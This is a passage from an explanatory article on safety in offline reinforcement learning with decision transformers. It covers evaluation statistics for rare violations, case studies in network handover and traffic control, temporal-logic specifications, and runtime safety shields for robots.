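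The check for randomness should use the same information the model receives. Under Guo and colleagues' five-step rule, the same action in the same state may or may not incur a cost, depending on how long the robot has been out of bounds. Adding a timer to the state would remove this apparent randomness. Real randomness leads to selection by luck, which can get worse when recordings are too short. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to control handovers, in which a mobile network passes a moving user from one cell to another. Some recordings had high returns because no handover failed, but failures might have occurred if the simulations had run longer than 300 seconds. Removing these recordings raised the average return of CQL, a critic-based method, from 20.7 to 23.1. The decision transformer scored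 23.4.

Counting the trajectories that meet both the return and cost targets measures joint coverage. Tetteh and Fleming found that even trained agents can produce few episodes with both a high return and a low cost. On one of the Button tasks, only 7 per cent of a policy's episodes stayed within the cost budget, though some of them had high returns. On the harder Goal task, the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

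Recoveries should be counted as whole manoeuvres because isolated safe steps may not teach the model how to escape. In Haroon and Fleming's comparison, imitating whole compliant trajectories met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, while imitating safe segments met it on only two, even though both methods had full cost labels.

The target check varied CDT's cost target on eight Goal and Button tasks. The measured cost barely changed, and it exceeded the budget even when the target was a fifth of the budget. A user who relied on the cost target for safety would have had almost no control over cost on these tasks.

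Longer episodes naturally contain more violations, so the comparison needs a baseline. If 1 per cent of 100-step episodes contain a violation and the risk per step is constant, about 10 per cent of 1,000-step episodes should contain one. If 30 per cent do, the policy becomes more dangerous as the episode continues, perhaps because its errors accumulate or its targets become unrealistic.

### What can offline evaluation estimate?

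Offline evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform using only recordings of other policies. One approach reweights the recorded episodes. An episode counts double if the new policy would have been twice as likely to produce its actions:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid o_t)},$$

where π is the new policy, β the behaviour policy and o_t the history up to step t. The averages of weighted return and weighted cost then estimate the new policy's results.

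The weights become extreme in long tasks. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a new policy that is 1 per cent more likely to take each recorded action produces a weight of about 21,000, and one that is 1 per cent less likely produces a weight of about 1/23,000. A few recorded episodes can therefore determine the whole estimate. The method also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown. It fails completely for the original decision transformer in tasks with continuous actions, because that model outputs a single exact action and so gives almost every recorded action a probability of zero.

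A critic or a world model can replace the weights, but both depend on data coverage. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) proves a limit on the error of one such value estimate for policies that keep to well-covered actions. With good coverage, offline evaluation can give a useful estimate of average reward or frequent costs. Liu and colleagues list more precise safety estimates as an important research direction, especially for critic-based methods.

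Rare violations are much harder to estimate because the recordings may contain none. Suppose a policy causes an accident once in 1,000 episodes. Even 2,000 recorded episodes of that policy would have a 14 per cent chance of containing no accidents. If the recordings came from a different policy and reweighting left the equivalent of 50 useful episodes, that chance would be 95 per cent. If no accident was recorded, the estimated accident rate would be zero, and so would any estimate of its uncertainty based on the spread of the observed costs.

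Test runs have a similar limit. If a policy has a probability p of violating the rule in each independent trial, the chance of 300 trials without a violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So 300 clean trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. DSRL uses 20 test episodes for each trained policy and threshold. Even if all 20 were clean, the violation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the same confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and below one in a million takes about 3 million.

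The trials must be independent and represent the conditions of use. Three hundred consecutive steps do not count as 300 trials, and neither do 300 runs from the same starting position on the same dry floor. Choosing the policy after testing also weakens the evidence. If a developer tests ten target settings, each with a true violation rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a violation is about 40 per cent, so the chosen setting needs a fresh set of trials.

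This takes a long time in slow systems. The handover controller, for example, holds each setting for tens of minutes. At 20 minutes per decision and 17 decisions per episode, 300 episodes on one pair of cells would take 71 days. A simulator may allow more trials, but they would measure only the violation rate in the simulator.

### Trials in operational systems

Alizadeh and colleagues at Ericsson ran their handover tests in the company's own 5G network simulator. The model could leave one handover setting unchanged or move it by 1 decibel at a time, within a range of −8 to +8 decibels. The technical standard allows −24 to +24, but the researchers consider that range unsafe for the service. Under heavy traffic, at user speeds absent from training, the decision transformer's return was 4 per cent higher than the existing rule-based method's, but it was 1 per cent lower when the traffic load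 was also new.

*DRDT3* (2025) lists traffic signal control among the real-world applications of decision transformers, but the study it cites, *Traffic Signal Control Using Lightweight Transformers* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2023), used a simulator, with some road layouts taken from real cities. The model chose among fixed combinations of green lights designed to prevent collisions, so its mistakes would mainly cause congestion.

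Huang and colleagues trained one version on recordings of a conventional controller. Without further practice, it reduced delays in the five smallest road networks and increased them in the three largest. On a grid of 16 junctions, the average delay was 447 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for the original controller. After ten hour-long practice episodes, the average fell to 50 seconds, but in a real city, drivers would have experienced the delays during those episodes.

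The driving results in DSRL also come from a simulator, MetaDrive. For drones, *Decision Transformer-Based Drone Trajectory Planning with Dynamic Safety-Efficiency Trade-Offs* (2025) proposes changing the requested return to trade safety against efficiency without retraining. This is convenient for an operator, but it sets a preference without enforcing a safety limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that decision transformers for drones and communication networks still need safety filters and checks on data coverage.

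### What do formal specifications add?

A formal specification can express rules that a total cost captures poorly, such as "if the robot leaves the permitted area, it must return within five steps". Guo and colleagues write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, which gives each trajectory a *robustness value*. If the rule is that the robot must stay within 1 metre of a centre line, this value is the smallest margin at any point in the trajectory. A robot that strays at most 0.95 metres from the line has a robustness of 0.05, and one that reaches 1.2 metres has −0.2.

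One version of the decision transformer replaces the cost token with two robustness values, one for the trajectory so far and one for the rest. In training, both values come from the recorded trajectory. At deployment, a program calculates the first from the robot's path, and the user requests the second. This version obeyed the five-step rule in 86 per cent of Circle episodes, compared with 49 per cent for CDT. It still broke the rule in the other 14 per cent because the specification is another condition for the model to match. Poor data coverage and trajectories that were safe by luck can therefore still mislead it.

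*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues) puts the rule into the training loss instead. A program translates the rule into a small state machine, which tracks whether an imagined trajectory has obeyed it so far. The loss penalises the model when its trajectories are unlikely to satisfy the rule. This requires a separate learned model of the environment, because a decision transformer does not predict states.

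In a small grid world with bombs, the plain decision transformer always hit a bomb. Training with the rule "never enter a bomb" prevented this, but the agent reached a goal in only half the runs. When the rule also included "reach a goal" and the penalty had a higher weight, the agent avoided the bombs and reached a goal in every run. A specification therefore has to include the task as well as the danger, or an agent that achieves nothing may satisfy it.

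### What must a runtime filter know?

A runtime safety filter, also called a *shield*, checks each action before the robot executes it. The robot in the earlier braking example moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.1 metres between decisions at full speed. At 0.62 metres from a hazard, the filter allows another step because the robot will still have 0.52 metres, which is enough to stop. At 0.52 metres, another step at full speed would leave only 0.42 metres, so the filter overrides the model and brakes.

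Unlike a cost target, this rule does not depend on which trajectories were in the training data. If the filter's assumptions are correct, it stops the robot whatever return the user requests. But it requires the robot's speed, position and braking ability, and a working fallback action. If a wet floor reduces braking to 0.8 metres per second each second, the stopping distance is 0.625 metres, and a robot that starts to brake at 0.52 metres will enter the hazard at about 0.4 metres per second. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, the margin would have to be 0.1 metres larger.

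Ansarifard and colleagues note that shields usually require an explicit model of the environment and can enforce only rules about what must never happen. A shield can keep a robot out of a hazard but can't ensure that it eventually reaches its goal. Simple limits on actions, such as those on the handover setting, require less knowledge of the environment but protect against fewer dangers.

A learned filter does not need a hand-written model. The FOCAL method of Keswani and colleagues samples actions more cautiously when its critic estimates that a violation is near, then uses learned critics to choose among them. But if the critic wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, both precautions can fail at once.

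The tests should use the model and filter together, because each intervention changes the history the decision transformer receives. After an emergency stop, the context window contains an action the model did not output, and the requested return may no longer be achievable. Developers should also record how often the filter intervenes. Interventions are usually much more common than violations, so a few hundred trials can reveal a change in the model's behaviour long before there are enough to measure a small accident rate. The count will miss any hazard that the filter can't detect.
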